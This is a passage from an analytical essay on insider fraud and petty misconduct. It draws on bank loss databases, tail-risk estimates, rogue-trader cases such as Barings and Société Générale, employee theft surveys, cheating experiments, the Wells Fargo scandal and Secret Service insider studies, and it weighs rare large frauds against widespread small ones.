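Aldasoro and colleagues used data from ORX, a consortium through which banks share anonymised loss records. Their sample contains more than 700,000 loss events at 74 large banks from 2002 to the end of 2017. Losses rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, mainly because banks paid for improper business practices before the crisis, such as the mis-selling of mortgage-backed securities. These losses became larger but not more frequent.

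The paper estimates how much each kind of event would add to losses in an exceptionally bad year. It defines unexpected loss as the gap between an average year and the 99.9th percentile, a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The breakdown of internal fraud by business line makes an interesting comparison with the Basel figures:

| Business line | Share of internal frauds (Basel) | Share of annual internal-fraud loss (Basel) | Share of unexpected internal-fraud loss (ORX) |
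|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 71% | 33% | 3% |
| Trading and sales | 2% | 24% | 79% |

The last column comes from adding up the paper's figures for the separate business lines, which total €4.6bn for internal fraud. Most of the frauds occur in retail banking, but trading accounts for most of the risk of an extreme loss. The exact figure of 79% is unreliable, because the two datasets cover different banks and years, and the method behind the last column depends on the variance of losses, which one enormous fraud can inflate. It is still believable that most of the risk lies in trading, because a trading desk, unlike a branch, can lose billions.

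In these records, banks took an average of 299 days to discover an internal fraud (compared with 117 for an external one) and another 149 to enter the loss in their accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the delay to insiders' efforts to conceal the fraud.

ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) describes a database that has grown to 1,292,110 events and €674bn of gross losses. It compares 79 banks between 2020 and 2025. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. The detailed breakdown by business line and event type is only in the full report, available to members and paying customers, so we cannot use the headline figures to update internal fraud's share of the loss.

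The average loss in bank loss data can vary widely, even with more than a million events. The mean across the whole database is about €522,000. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* gives a mean of €231,651 for 2023, less than half as much, and a highest annual mean in six years of €360,718. Years with very large legal settlements probably account for much of the difference.

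### Estimating the tail

The counts in the Basel Committee's size table give a rough estimate of the Pareto tail index α. If N₁ losses exceed x₁ and N₂ exceed a larger amount x₂, then

α = log(N₁/N₂) / log(x₂/x₁)

The banks logged 3,582 losses of at least €1m and 374 of at least €10m, which gives a Pareto exponent α of 0.98. The estimate is also 0.98 between €100,000 and €1m, and 0.96 between €10m and €100m. When α is 1, every tenfold band of loss sizes contains the same amount of money. The three bands between €100,000 and €100m come close to this, with €8.1bn, €8.8bn and €8.2bn. The total therefore depends on how many more bands lie above €100m, so most of the uncertainty about it comes from not knowing the largest loss a bank could suffer.

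Marco Moscadelli, an economist at the Bank of Italy, made a more careful estimate in *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), using the losses that 89 banks had reported for 2001. He used the peaks-over-threshold method, in which the analyst picks a high threshold, discards everything below it and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. The probability that an excess is greater than y is

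(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and the shape parameter ξ equals 1/α. A ξ of 1 or more means an infinite mean. Moscadelli pooled the banks and estimated ξ for each of eight business lines. It was above 1 in six of them, ranging from 0.85 in asset management to 1.39 in commercial banking.

When ξ is below 1, the mean excess over the threshold is β/(1 − ξ), which is 5β when ξ is 0.8, 10β when it is 0.9 and 20β when it is 0.95. Small changes in ξ therefore make a large difference to the mean, and changes of this size are well within the margin of error. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 400 losses and an estimate of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8, where the mean excess is 5β, to about 1.2, where it is infinite.

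Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined these results in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006) and warned that mixing losses from different sources can make a tail look heavier than it is for any one of them. For example, losses at a small savings bank and a global investment bank might each have a finite mean, while the pooled tail partly reflects the difference in the banks' sizes. Moscadelli's highest estimate, 1.39 for commercial banking, may have a similar problem. The Basel Committee notes that commercial-banking losses for 2001 largely reflected damage to physical assets, so one extraordinary event probably had a large effect on the estimate.

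The 2008 data partly support this criticism. At the typical bank, one in twenty losses above €20,000 exceeded €4.7m in corporate finance and €296,000 in retail banking. Pooling such different businesses is bound to affect the tail. But the committee also found that loss severity was fairly consistent across regions, and without pooling there is almost nothing to analyse, because the 119 banks had three or four hundred losses above €10m in total, or about three per bank.

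Loss estimates from the same data can depend heavily on the method. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the 99.9th percentile of annual losses for the ORX banks at €57bn with a simple formula and €117bn with a model that used the generalised Pareto distribution. Their estimates of the expected annual loss were €24bn and €45bn respectively. The uncertainty therefore affects averages as well as extreme scenarios, which is a problem for estimates that multiply frequency by mean severity.

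### Barings, 1995

A rogue trader takes positions the employer has not authorised and hides them. Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. He was in charge of both the trading floor and the back office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could make a trade and decide how it appeared in the books. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse of Barings and published its report in July 1995.

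Leeson opened an account numbered 88888 in July 1992, supposedly for trading errors, and arranged for most of the reports to London to leave it out. He booked losses there and profits in the accounts that his managers could see. The inquiry reconstructed the hidden loss:

| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2m |
| End of 1993 | £23m |
| End of 1994 | £208m |
| 27 February 1995 | £827m |

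The loss grew about elevenfold in 1993 and ninefold in 1994, then quadrupled in two months. Leeson sold options to raise cash and built a huge bet that Japanese shares would rise. When they fell after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, he bought more. His managers believed he was making low-risk profits from small price differences between exchanges, and the London office kept sending money to cover the deposits the exchanges required.

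Barings had several warnings before it collapsed. In the summer of 1994 its internal auditors reported that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement and could override the controls, but the bank did not separate the roles. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked about account 88888, and external auditors found a discrepancy of about £50m, for which Leeson produced forged documents. He fled in February, and the bank collapsed within days because the loss exceeded its capital. The inquiry blamed both his concealed trading and a failure of the most basic controls.

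### Société Générale, 2008

Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale. His desk was supposed to offset each bet with an opposite one and keep only a small net exposure. He had earlier worked in the middle office, which checks and processes trades, so he understood the controls. The bank's internal inspectors published their findings in May 2008.

Kerviel began in 2005 with unauthorised positions in individual shares, which were small compared with his later ones. He then moved to stock-index futures, which let a trader take on a large exposure for a small deposit. By mid-2007 he had a position of about €28bn and a hidden loss of more than €2bn. The market then moved in his favour, and he ended the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5bn. To conceal the real trades, he entered fictitious ones that appeared to offset them, then cancelled the fictitious trades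 before anyone tried to confirm them.

In January 2008 he bet about €49bn that European share prices would rise, even though his whole desk had a limit of €125m. The bank discovered the position over the weekend of 19 and 20 January and sold it during the next three days as markets fell. Its loss was €4.9bn after subtracting the hidden profit from 2007.

The inspectors counted more than 70 alerts that could have exposed Kerviel. In November 2007 Eurex, a derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank with questions about his trading. Staff typically followed up an alert by asking Kerviel for an explanation, which they accepted without checking. France's banking regulator fined the bank €4m for serious weaknesses in its controls. In 2016 an appeal court reduced the damages he owed the bank from €4.9bn to €1m because of the bank's own failings.

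Neither Leeson nor Kerviel was particularly senior, and ACFE's survey would probably class Kerviel as an ordinary employee. Kerviel was able to do so much damage because he had access to leveraged futures and his trading limits were weakly enforced. Both men needed effort and knowledge of the back office to hide their trades, but they went undetected mainly because colleagues did not check simple facts, such as whether a counterparty had really made a trade. Their positions also grew as Cheynel and colleagues' model of escalating manipulation would predict, although the need to recover earlier losses can explain Leeson's escalation equally well.

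### One trader against a year of ordinary fraud

Société Générale's €4.9bn loss equals about eight years of internal fraud at all 119 banks in the Basel exercise combined, or about 25 years of their retail-banking frauds. Barings lost £827m, or €1.04bn at the Basel Committee's exchange rate. Without adjusting for inflation, that equals about 21 months of internal fraud at the 119 banks. The average bank in the exercise would have taken about 200 years to lose as much as Barings through internal fraud at its usual rate.

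The Basel figures for internal fraud cannot include Kerviel's loss. Even spread over ten years, it would have added €490m a year to trading fraud, and the reported total was only €146m a year. If one of the 119 banks had added the loss to a five-year record, internal fraud would have risen from 6% to about 15% of all operational loss, and trading's share of internal fraud from 24% to 71%.

The weight such a loss deserves depends on how often it happens. One every eight years would roughly double the internal fraud losses of a group of banks this size, while one every 80 years would add a tenth. Barings and Société Générale can't be used to estimate the rate, because they are famous for the size of their losses. There are also smaller cases in between, including that of a currency trader in the US Secret Service's 2004 study of banking insiders.

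Banks seem to take the risk of internal fraud seriously. The 2008 exercise also collected scenarios, which are losses a bank thinks it could suffer, whether or not it ever has. At the typical bank, 12% of these scenarios concerned internal fraud, about twice the category's share of actual losses. This share reflects how much attention banks paid to the risk and doesn't measure how likely it was.

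### Losses that the records miss

The €20,000 threshold excludes most petty misconduct. In the Basel data, losses below it, of all types, made up 98.5% of events but only 19% of the money. That makes it hard to argue that small losses account for most of the total, though the count is incomplete. Many banks did not record the smallest losses. Some combined frequent small losses into a single entry, and the Basel Committee removed these entries because they did not describe individual events.

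The balance between small and large losses also varies by region. Losses below €20,000 made up 75% of the money lost at the typical Japanese bank and 8% at the typical North American one. Part of the gap arises because Japanese banks recorded smaller losses. They also reported far fewer large losses for their size, which left small losses as a larger share of the total.

Petty fraud would match the €600m of larger internal fraud only if each of the 119 banks lost another €5m a year to it. That would take about 1,000 thefts of €5,000 or 25,000 thefts of €200 at each bank every year. The first seems unlikely to escape notice, and the second would require widespread dishonesty even at a very large bank.

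The recorded amount can be wrong too. *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (Paredes and Vega, 2019) treats each recorded loss as the true loss plus a random error, and includes it in the database only if the total exceeds the threshold. The paper's losses are simulated, so they do not show how large the errors are in practice. Banks can also have trouble classifying losses. Some American institutions in the 2004 exercise did not separate internal from external fraud, so the Federal Reserve had to create an extra category for their cases.

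A more serious problem is that losses from staff breaking rules for their employer's benefit often fall under "clients, products and business practices". The category's formal definition refers to unintentional or negligent failures, but Aldasoro and colleagues list aggressive sales, misuse of confidential information and account churning (excessive trading to generate fees) under it. People generally do these things on purpose. If deliberate misconduct by staff caused 12% of the losses in this category, those losses would equal all the internal fraud losses the 119 banks recorded. Some of this misconduct could be petty but on a huge scale, as when Wells Fargo staff opened accounts customers had not requested.

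An event also enters the database only if it costs the bank money. If Kerviel had closed his positions at the end of 2007, his unauthorised trading would have made a profit, and the bank would have had no trading loss to record. The same rule leaves out harm to customers unless the bank pays for it. If an adviser sells a pensioner an unsuitable investment and she loses €50,000, the bank records nothing until it compensates her or pays a fine. On average, banks record business-practice losses more than two years after the event.

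## Petty theft and cheating: self-reports, shop losses and experiments

Bank databases leave out most small thefts, and fraud examiners report their largest cases. Evidence for the petty-misconduct hypothesis therefore has to come mainly from employees' own admissions, shops' stock counts and experiments in which people can cheat for money.

### What employees admit

Starting in 1978, the sociologists John Clark and Richard Hollinger sent an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of staff at 16 retail chains, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers in three American metropolitan areas. They received 9,175 replies, a 54% response rate. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, published the results in 1983 as *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations*. About a third of respondents admitted taking something from their employer in the previous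 year: 35% in retail, 33% in hospitals and 28% in manufacturing.

Much of this was minor. The most common offence in shops was misusing the staff discount, which 29% admitted, while 7% had taken merchandise and 3% cash. In hospitals, 27% had taken supplies such as linen and bandages, and 8% medication meant for patients. An Office of Justice Programs abstract (1983) of a book by the same researchers presents the one-third figure as a correction to earlier claims that nearly everyone steals.

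The questionnaire also asked how often people did these things, so we can roughly estimate how concentrated petty theft is. The last column below counts "almost daily" as 250 times a year, "about once a week" as 50, "4 to 12 times a year" as eight and "1 to 3 times a year" as two.

| Offence | Staff who admitted it | Staff who did it weekly or more | Estimated share of all acts by the weekly-or-more group |
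|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the discount (retail) | 28.9% | 3.0% | 70% |
| Taking merchandise (retail) | 6.6% | 0.7% | 79% |
| Taking supplies (hospitals) | 27.3% | 1.0% | 47% |
| Taking patients' medication (hospitals) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 60% |

So even among petty thieves, a small minority seems to commit most of the thefts. The estimate is fragile, because 0.7% of the retail sample is only about 25 people, and a few who ticked "almost daily" as a joke would change it considerably. It also counts thefts rather than the value of what was stolen. Clark and Hollinger did not ask what the goods were worth, so we cannot calculate total losses from their survey.

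The evidence for the petty-misconduct hypothesis is probably stronger for wasted time than for stolen goods. In retail, 56% of staff took long lunches or breaks without approval, 7% of them almost daily. The same conversion gives about 26 long breaks per employee per year. If each one wastes 15 minutes of a worker's time at $20 an hour, a firm with 1,000 staff loses about $128,000 a year. That is more than the median fraud in ACFE's survey, but a single fraud of ACFE's mean size would equal eleven years of long breaks at that firm. The $128,000 is also a loss only if long breaks reduce the amount of work done, and often they don't.

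People may hide their thefts even in an anonymous survey, and Clark and Hollinger regarded their figures as conservative. The response rate is less of a problem than it looks, because many of the people who failed to reply had already left their jobs. Excluding them raised it to between 56% and 74% in the five firms the researchers checked. But leavers may well have stolen more than those who stayed, since the survey found more theft among younger staff and those looking for another job.

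Employee theft rates also varied fourfold between retail companies. They did not differ significantly between Cleveland and Dallas–Fort Worth, even though Dallas–Fort Worth had nearly twice the larceny rate. The best predictor of theft was how likely employees thought they were to get caught. Within each industry, the groups with the freest access to the goods, such as sales clerks and nurses, reported the most theft. An employee's position therefore matters for petty theft too, through access to a stockroom rather than authority over a payment system.

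Later surveys are harder to interpret. A survey by the forensic accountants Michael G. Kessler & Associates found that 79% of workers "have or would consider" stealing from their employers (Jacoby, 1999, *Battling workplace theft*). That wording includes people who have never taken anything. Commenting on a later run of the Kessler survey, Hollinger wrote that theft of office supplies was just as high as in his study more than 30 years earlier. That run also found that 63% of respondents regularly checked social media at work, which many employers would not regard as misconduct.

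Surveys that ask people about their colleagues don't depend on confessions, but several respondents can report the same thief. In a KPMG survey of American workers cited by ERIM, a Dutch management research institute, 18% had seen a colleague steal the organisation's property within a year, and 21% had seen one overclaim expenses. If each respondent could observe 20 colleagues and noticed every theft, 18% would see a theft if about 1% of staff stole. If witnesses miss most thefts, the true share of thieves is much higher than 1%.

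### Stock that goes missing

Shops estimate their losses from petty theft by measuring shrinkage, the difference between the stock they should have and the stock they count. The National Retail Federation's *Retail Security Survey* (2023) covered 177 American retail brands that accounted for 22% of the country's retail sales. Average shrinkage in 2022 was 1.6% of sales. Respondents attributed 29% of it to theft by staff, 36% to theft by outsiders, 27% to mistakes and failed controls, and the rest to other or unknown causes. The federation applied the 1.6% rate to all American retail sales and estimated total shrinkage at $112.1bn, of which theft by staff would be about $32.5bn.

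The 29% is the weak point because a stock count shows that a jacket is missing but not whether a customer took it, a cashier gave it to a friend or the warehouse never sent it. The federation asked senior loss-prevention executives to divide their shrinkage between these causes, so the percentages combine some investigated cases with a lot of judgement. Clark and Hollinger wrote in 1983 that most inventory experts would privately admit that separating out staff theft was virtually impossible. Shops now have better cameras and till software, but they still have stock losses they can't explain.

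Retailers also differ in what they count as shrinkage. In the 2023 survey, 78% of respondents excluded losses of online goods and 57% excluded losses in the supply chain. In December 2023 the federation withdrew a separate report's claim that organised retail crime caused nearly half of all shrinkage, after journalists traced it to a misused figure. That claim concerned outsiders, but it shows that people can easily mistake a guess about the causes of shrinkage for a measurement.

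The share of losses that retailers attribute to staff has fallen substantially. It was roughly 45% in studies described by the Los Angeles Times (1989) and about 39% in 1995, or $10.4bn out of $27bn, according to the University of Florida's *UF Survey Shows Retail Theft Has A Multibillion Impact On U.S. Economy* (1996). The federation credits better technology and training with reducing losses from staff theft. Executives may also blame shoplifters more readily because they now worry more about organised shoplifting. The 2023 survey was the last of its kind. Its successors focus on theft and violence, and the main findings in 2025 were about outsiders and digital fraud, according to ASIS International's *External Theft Incidents Increased 19 Percent in 2024, Retail Report Finds*.

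The $32.5bn looks doubtful, or at least less like petty theft, when compared with the number of workers. American retailers employ roughly 15.5 million people. If 35% of them steal, as in Clark and Hollinger's survey, each thief would have to take about $6,000 a year on average. Yet far more of the retail staff in that survey admitted misusing a discount than taking merchandise or cash. So either the total is too high, or a minority of staff steal far more than the rest. At the federation's average of $2,180 per investigated staff theft, it would take about 15 million such cases a year to reach the total, almost one for every worker in the industry.

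Employees who steal take more on average than shoplifters do. The Los Angeles Times reported that 11 retail chains had recovered an average of $890 from each employee they caught and $57 from each shoplifter. The totals imply that the chains caught about 8,000 employees and more than 90,000 shoplifters, but they still recovered more money overall from the employees.

The gift shop at the Kennedy Center, an arts centre in Washington, took in $400,000 a year and was losing $150,000 to petty theft, according to a New York Times column. Its manager, Dan Weiss, looked for an embezzler and found none. Instead, dozens of elderly art lovers were each stealing a little. This is a good example of the petty-misconduct hypothesis, but people retell the story because it is surprising, so it gives little idea how often such investigations end this way.

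### Experiments with dice and number puzzles

In experiments, researchers don't have to guess who took what, because they know how much honest participants would earn. The matrix task gives participants 20 grids of numbers and a few minutes to find the pair in each grid that adds up to 10. They then mark their own work, throw away the sheet and claim payment for the number they say they solved. A control group hands in its sheets, and the difference between the two groups' averages measures the cheating.

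In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and most versions pay more for higher numbers. The researcher cannot tell whether any one person lied but can compare the reports with the one-in-six chance of each number. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced a well-known version in *Lies in Disguise* (2013), where a roll of one to five paid that many Swiss francs and a six paid nothing. About 6% of participants reported a six, compared with the nearly 17% expected if everyone were honest. Since hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, the researchers inferred that about 39% of participants were honest. They estimated that about a fifth lied to get the maximum of five francs, while others lied but claimed only four.

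Two syntheses from 2019 combined many such experiments. *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, covered 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 is the average expected from honest reporting and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was about 0.23, so participants gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This average hardly changed with the size of the maximum payment, which ranged from a few cents to about $50.

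In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments using matrix tasks, die rolls, coin flips and games in which one player can mislead another. Unlike Abeler and colleagues, they found that the size of the reward affected dishonesty. They also found substantial evidence of publication bias. Similar percentages of people lied in matrix and die-roll tasks, but those who lied about dice lied by considerably more. This is probably because anyone could roll a five, whereas a claim to have solved all 20 puzzles in a few minutes is hard to believe. The number of "big cheaters" in an experiment may therefore depend on whether a big lie would be plausible.

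An average of 0.23 could result from everyone cheating a little, or from 23% of people claiming the maximum and everyone else being honest. In a small matrix experiment, *Collective Honesty?*, the 23 participants who signed no honesty statement claimed an average of 1.8 more puzzles than they had solved. Only nine of them had over-reported, by nearly five puzzles each.

### Ariely's big and little cheaters

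The behavioural economist Dan Ariely has made the most direct experimental argument for the petty-misconduct hypothesis. In NPR's *Many Of Us Are Small-Stakes Cheaters, But Why?* (2012), he described matrix experiments in which about 30,000 people received $1 for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. The researchers had altered the shredder to cut only the edges of the sheets, so they could check each person's claim. Ariely reported that 12 big cheaters stole a total of $150, while 18,000 little cheaters stole a total of $36,000. In an essay excerpted by the blog Farnam Street, he concluded that "small-scale mass cheating, not the high-profile cases" does the most damage to society.

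The totals differ between accounts. *The moral code and dishonesty*, from South Australia's anti-corruption agency, ICAC, reports that among more than 40,000 participants, 20 big cheaters stole a total of $400 and more than 28,000 little cheaters stole a total of over $50,000. The difference could reflect a later count. But $400 is $20 per big cheater, the most that anyone could earn, so either the big cheaters solved no puzzles or the figure includes money they earned honestly. Neither account includes the underlying data.

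Even if the totals are exactly right, they say little about theft at work, because the payment rule made the result almost inevitable. Participants typically solved about four of the 20 puzzles, so nobody could steal much more than $16. The average little cheater stole $2. The worst possible cheater could therefore do only about eight times as much damage as an ordinary one:

big cheaters cost more only if (number of big cheaters) × $16 > (number of little cheaters) × $2

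To cost as much in total as the little cheaters, the big cheaters would have needed to number at least one for every eight little ones, but there was only one for every 1,500.

Without the cap, the 12 big cheaters could have matched the others' $36,000 by stealing $3,000 each. That is 1,500 times what a little cheater took, but such ratios are common at work, where a trader can lose billions while a colleague steals stationery. Cheating experiments give every participant the same small opportunity, which removes the differences in job position that matter so much in ACFE's survey and the banks' records. The experiments are good evidence that many people will cheat a little, but not that their cheating costs more than embezzlement.

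Ariely told NPR that white-collar crime mostly happens in small steps, each of which the offender rationalises. If he is right, some people who cheat a little will later cheat a lot, as in Cheynel and colleagues' model of escalating fraud. A five-minute experiment cannot show how many of them would go on to steal more.

### A failed replication and a retraction

The matrix task became famous through a 2008 paper by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely. In its first experiment, participants who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 puzzles after listing ten books they had read at school, but 2.77 after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. The researchers concluded that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit.

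Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, using a protocol that the original authors approved. The reminder had no detectable effect in the 19 laboratories that qualified for the main analysis, where people who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books.

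The replication also found almost no cheating. In the original experiment, participants who listed books and could cheat scored 1.16 puzzles higher than the matching control group. In the replication the gap was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.34. An exploratory analysis across all 25 laboratories found a gap of 0.56 using the control group's verified scores, as the original had, instead of its claimed scores. But some control participants may have solved puzzles without circling the numbers, which would lower their verified scores and make the other group look dishonest.

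The incentive was weak in both versions. The researchers paid only two of the 200 participants, chosen at random, at $10 a puzzle, so a false claim was worth about ten cents on average. They may have found little cheating because the reward was so small, and the result does not overturn the larger syntheses. But it is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone will inflate a score whenever nobody can check.

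Ariely and Mazar also wrote a 2012 paper with three others, claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which all five co-wrote, failed to reproduce the effect. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the 2012 studies, a field experiment with a car insurer. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). Ariely, who had obtained the insurance data, denied fabricating them.

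The retraction concerns different experiments and does not show that the totals for big and little cheaters are wrong, but it is a reason to examine the data behind those totals before relying on them.

### Prolific liars

Surveys of everyday lying find that a small share of people tell a large share of the lies, rather than everyone lying a little. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% of respondents reported none, and about 5% of respondents told half of all the lies.

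A single day's count can exaggerate the differences between people, because a usually honest person who lies a lot that day looks like a habitual liar. *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence* (Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan, 2022) addressed this by following 632 people for 91 days, during which they reported about 116,000 lies. The average was about two a day, and three-quarters of participants lied little throughout. The top 1% told more than 15 a day, which is roughly 7% of all the lies. Some people are therefore habitual liars, but they didn't tell most of the lies over the three months.

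People may misreport how often they lie. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014) tested this in *Being Honest About Dishonesty* and found that people who said they lied often also cheated more for money. Verschuere and colleagues note that the average reported die roll in that study was 3.63, compared with 3.50 for honest reporting and a maximum of six. That is only about 0.05 on Abeler and colleagues' scale, where 0 means honest reporting and 1 means everyone reports the maximum.

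These studies count lies rather than losses, and most everyday lies cost nobody money. They still weaken the usual view that everyone commits petty misconduct about equally. Together with Clark and Hollinger's frequency figures, they suggest that an employer with a petty theft problem may have a few persistent petty thieves. Such people are also rare offenders, but they are not in positions where they could do serious damage quickly.

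### Wells Fargo's two million accounts

Between 2002 and 2016, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The bank's chief executive promoted a target of eight products per household under the slogan "Eight is great". Branch staff had sales quotas, earned bonuses for meeting them and could lose their jobs if they fell short. To meet the quotas, some of them moved customers' money into new accounts without permission, or enrolled customers in online banking with invented email addresses.

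Wells Fargo's own analysis found that staff might have opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted 565,443 credit card applications without customers' authorisation, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's consent order of September 2016. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for such conduct over roughly five years. It paid penalties of $100m to the bureau, $35m to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (its main regulator) and $50m to Los Angeles. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million. In 2020 the bank paid another $3bn to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

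Each false account was trivial, and although thousands of junior employees opened them, the direct cost to customers was small even in total. The 2016 order identified about $2.4m in fees on the unauthorised accounts and cards, or a little over $1 for each one. That figure does not include the damage to some customers' credit records. The penalties of nearly $3.2bn were more than 1,300 times those fees. They were imposed for the scale of the deception, for letting it continue for so long and for misleading investors about how well the bank was selling its products.

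Banks record penalties like these as a few very large losses under "clients, products and business practices". Some of the largest entries in a loss database may therefore represent millions of petty acts that a regulator punished together.

Whether the scandal supports the petty-misconduct hypothesis depends on who counts as the offender. Branch staff committed the false acts, knew they were false and benefited through bonuses or by keeping their jobs. According to the statement of facts in the 2020 settlement, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016, and almost all of those who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches. If these staff count as the offenders, then the offenders were numerous and had little authority.

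Regulators increasingly blamed senior executives, who could make the opening of false accounts widespread without opening any themselves. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charged several former Wells Fargo executives and described the bank's sales goals as intentionally unreasonable. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a $17.5m penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, later accepted a $17m penalty and a ban, and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

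The second explanation fits the events better. Wells Fargo fired about a thousand people a year, yet employees kept opening false accounts because the quotas also applied to the replacements. A handful of executives could have removed that pressure at any time, but the bank did not abolish product sales goals for its branches until October 2016.

The offences at Wells Fargo also differed from ordinary petty theft because they shared a cause, a decision by a few well-placed people. If 100,000 employees each had an independent 5% chance of cheating in a given year, the number of cheats would almost always fall between about 4,860 and 5,140, and the employer could budget for the steady losses. A sales quota acts on all 100,000 at once and can push the rate to 20% or more, much as a single flaw in training could affect every copy of an AI model. Many small offences can then add up to a catastrophic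 loss, but only because they share a cause.

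## Case files of insider crime, espionage and sabotage

Experiments and stock counts can show how many people steal, but investigators' case files reveal much more about individual thieves. A good file records the offender's job, the method, the first known offence and the loss, which can help show whether the offender was skilled or merely well placed, and whether the offence grew over time. However, case files are a selective sample, because they cover only offenders who were caught and whose cases someone thought worth pursuing.

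### The currency trader in the 2004 banking study

The US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, worked with computer security specialists at Carnegie Mellon University on a series of studies of insiders. The first, *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), examined 23 incidents at American banks and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen involved fraud, four involved theft of intellectual property and four involved sabotage. Losses ranged from $168 to more than $691m.

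A currency trader caused the largest loss. He altered data in his bank's trading systems for about five years so that his losses looked like profits. The researchers do not name him, but the dates and the amount match the case of John Rusnak at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks.

Randazzo and colleagues do not list the losses case by case, but their figures make it very likely that the trader cost more than everyone else combined. Seven incidents cost more than $500,000. The other 16 cost at most $500,000 each, or $8m in total. Of the seven, one was the trader's fraud and another was an act of sabotage that cost about $3m. The remaining five would have to average $136m for the other 22 incidents to match the trader's loss. Losses of that size would be well-known banking disasters, and the researchers would be very unlikely to leave them out of an introduction that mentions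 a $215,000 credit-report fraud. If the six other large incidents averaged $3m, the trader caused about 96% of the total losses.

This percentage applies only to the sample, not to banks in general. The cases came from Secret Service files, news databases and court records. A $691m loss was certain to make the news, but most $168 losses never would. The Barings and Société Générale cases have the same selection bias.

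The study is often cited for its finding that insiders need little technical skill. They used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the incidents, and a script or program in only 9%. The trader's fraud, which accounted for most of the money lost across the incidents, was an exception that required a lot of skill. He had written much of the software that his employer used to record, confirm and audit trades, and he kept changing it to hide his losses in new ways.

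The trader might have failed despite his skill if the reporting line had been better designed. His supervisor also ran the department that audited him. When the auditors raised concerns, they were told to stop, in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

Skill also mattered in the sabotage cases, all four of which involved technical staff. One man, angry about his bonus, left behind a logic bomb, hidden code that runs at a set time or after a set event. In March 2002 it deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers. He had also bought put options on the company's shares, which would have made him money if the price fell. The attack was planned and technically competent, but the repairs cost less than half of 1% of what the trader lost.

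### Means and medians in the 2012 study

Carnegie Mellon and the Secret Service returned to the subject eight years later in a report with the same main title, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012). It analysed 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, all from 2005 or later. All but one of the insider cases ended in a conviction. Most of the victims were financial firms.

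The report's executive summary gives average losses of $200,105 for managers and $112,188 for non-managers. It also gives averages of $382,750 for frauds that lasted less than 32 months and $479,000 for longer ones. These figures look incompatible, since both of the second pair are far above both of the first. The explanation is in the body of the report, where a chart shows that the first pair are medians:

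| | Managers | Non-managers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31 | 30 |
| Median loss | $200,105 | $112,188 |
| Mean loss | $1,502,736 | $287,792 |
| Mean duration | 33 months | 18 months |

The second pair of figures, $382,750 and $479,000, seem to be means that leave out the costliest case, a $28m fraud. The report's other averages imply a total loss of about $61.5m across all 80 cases. Without the $28m fraud, the remaining 79 cases averaged about $424,000, close to the midpoint of the two figures. Including that fraud in either group would have raised the group's average by at least $700,000.

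A manager must have committed the $28m fraud, because everyone in the study other than the managers caused losses of only about $15m in total. Among the 61 insiders whose rank is known, managers caused 84% of the loss. Excluding the $28m fraud, they still caused about two-thirds.

Managers' frauds cost more mainly because they lasted longer. Dividing the median loss by the mean duration gives about $6,100 a month for managers and $6,200 for non-managers. The means, excluding the $28m fraud, are also fairly close, at $18,800 and $16,000 a month. In ACFE's survey, executives took money much faster than employees, but most of the managers here ran branches or departments, and few would have had an executive's authority.

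Differences among the non-managers also point to placement. Six accountants caused a mean loss of $472,096 over 41 months, while four technical employees caused a mean loss of $104,430 over 26 months. The accountants could transfer money and were often the only people checking the accounts. (The executive summary puts their mean beside the managers' median, which makes accountants look more than twice as costly as managers.)

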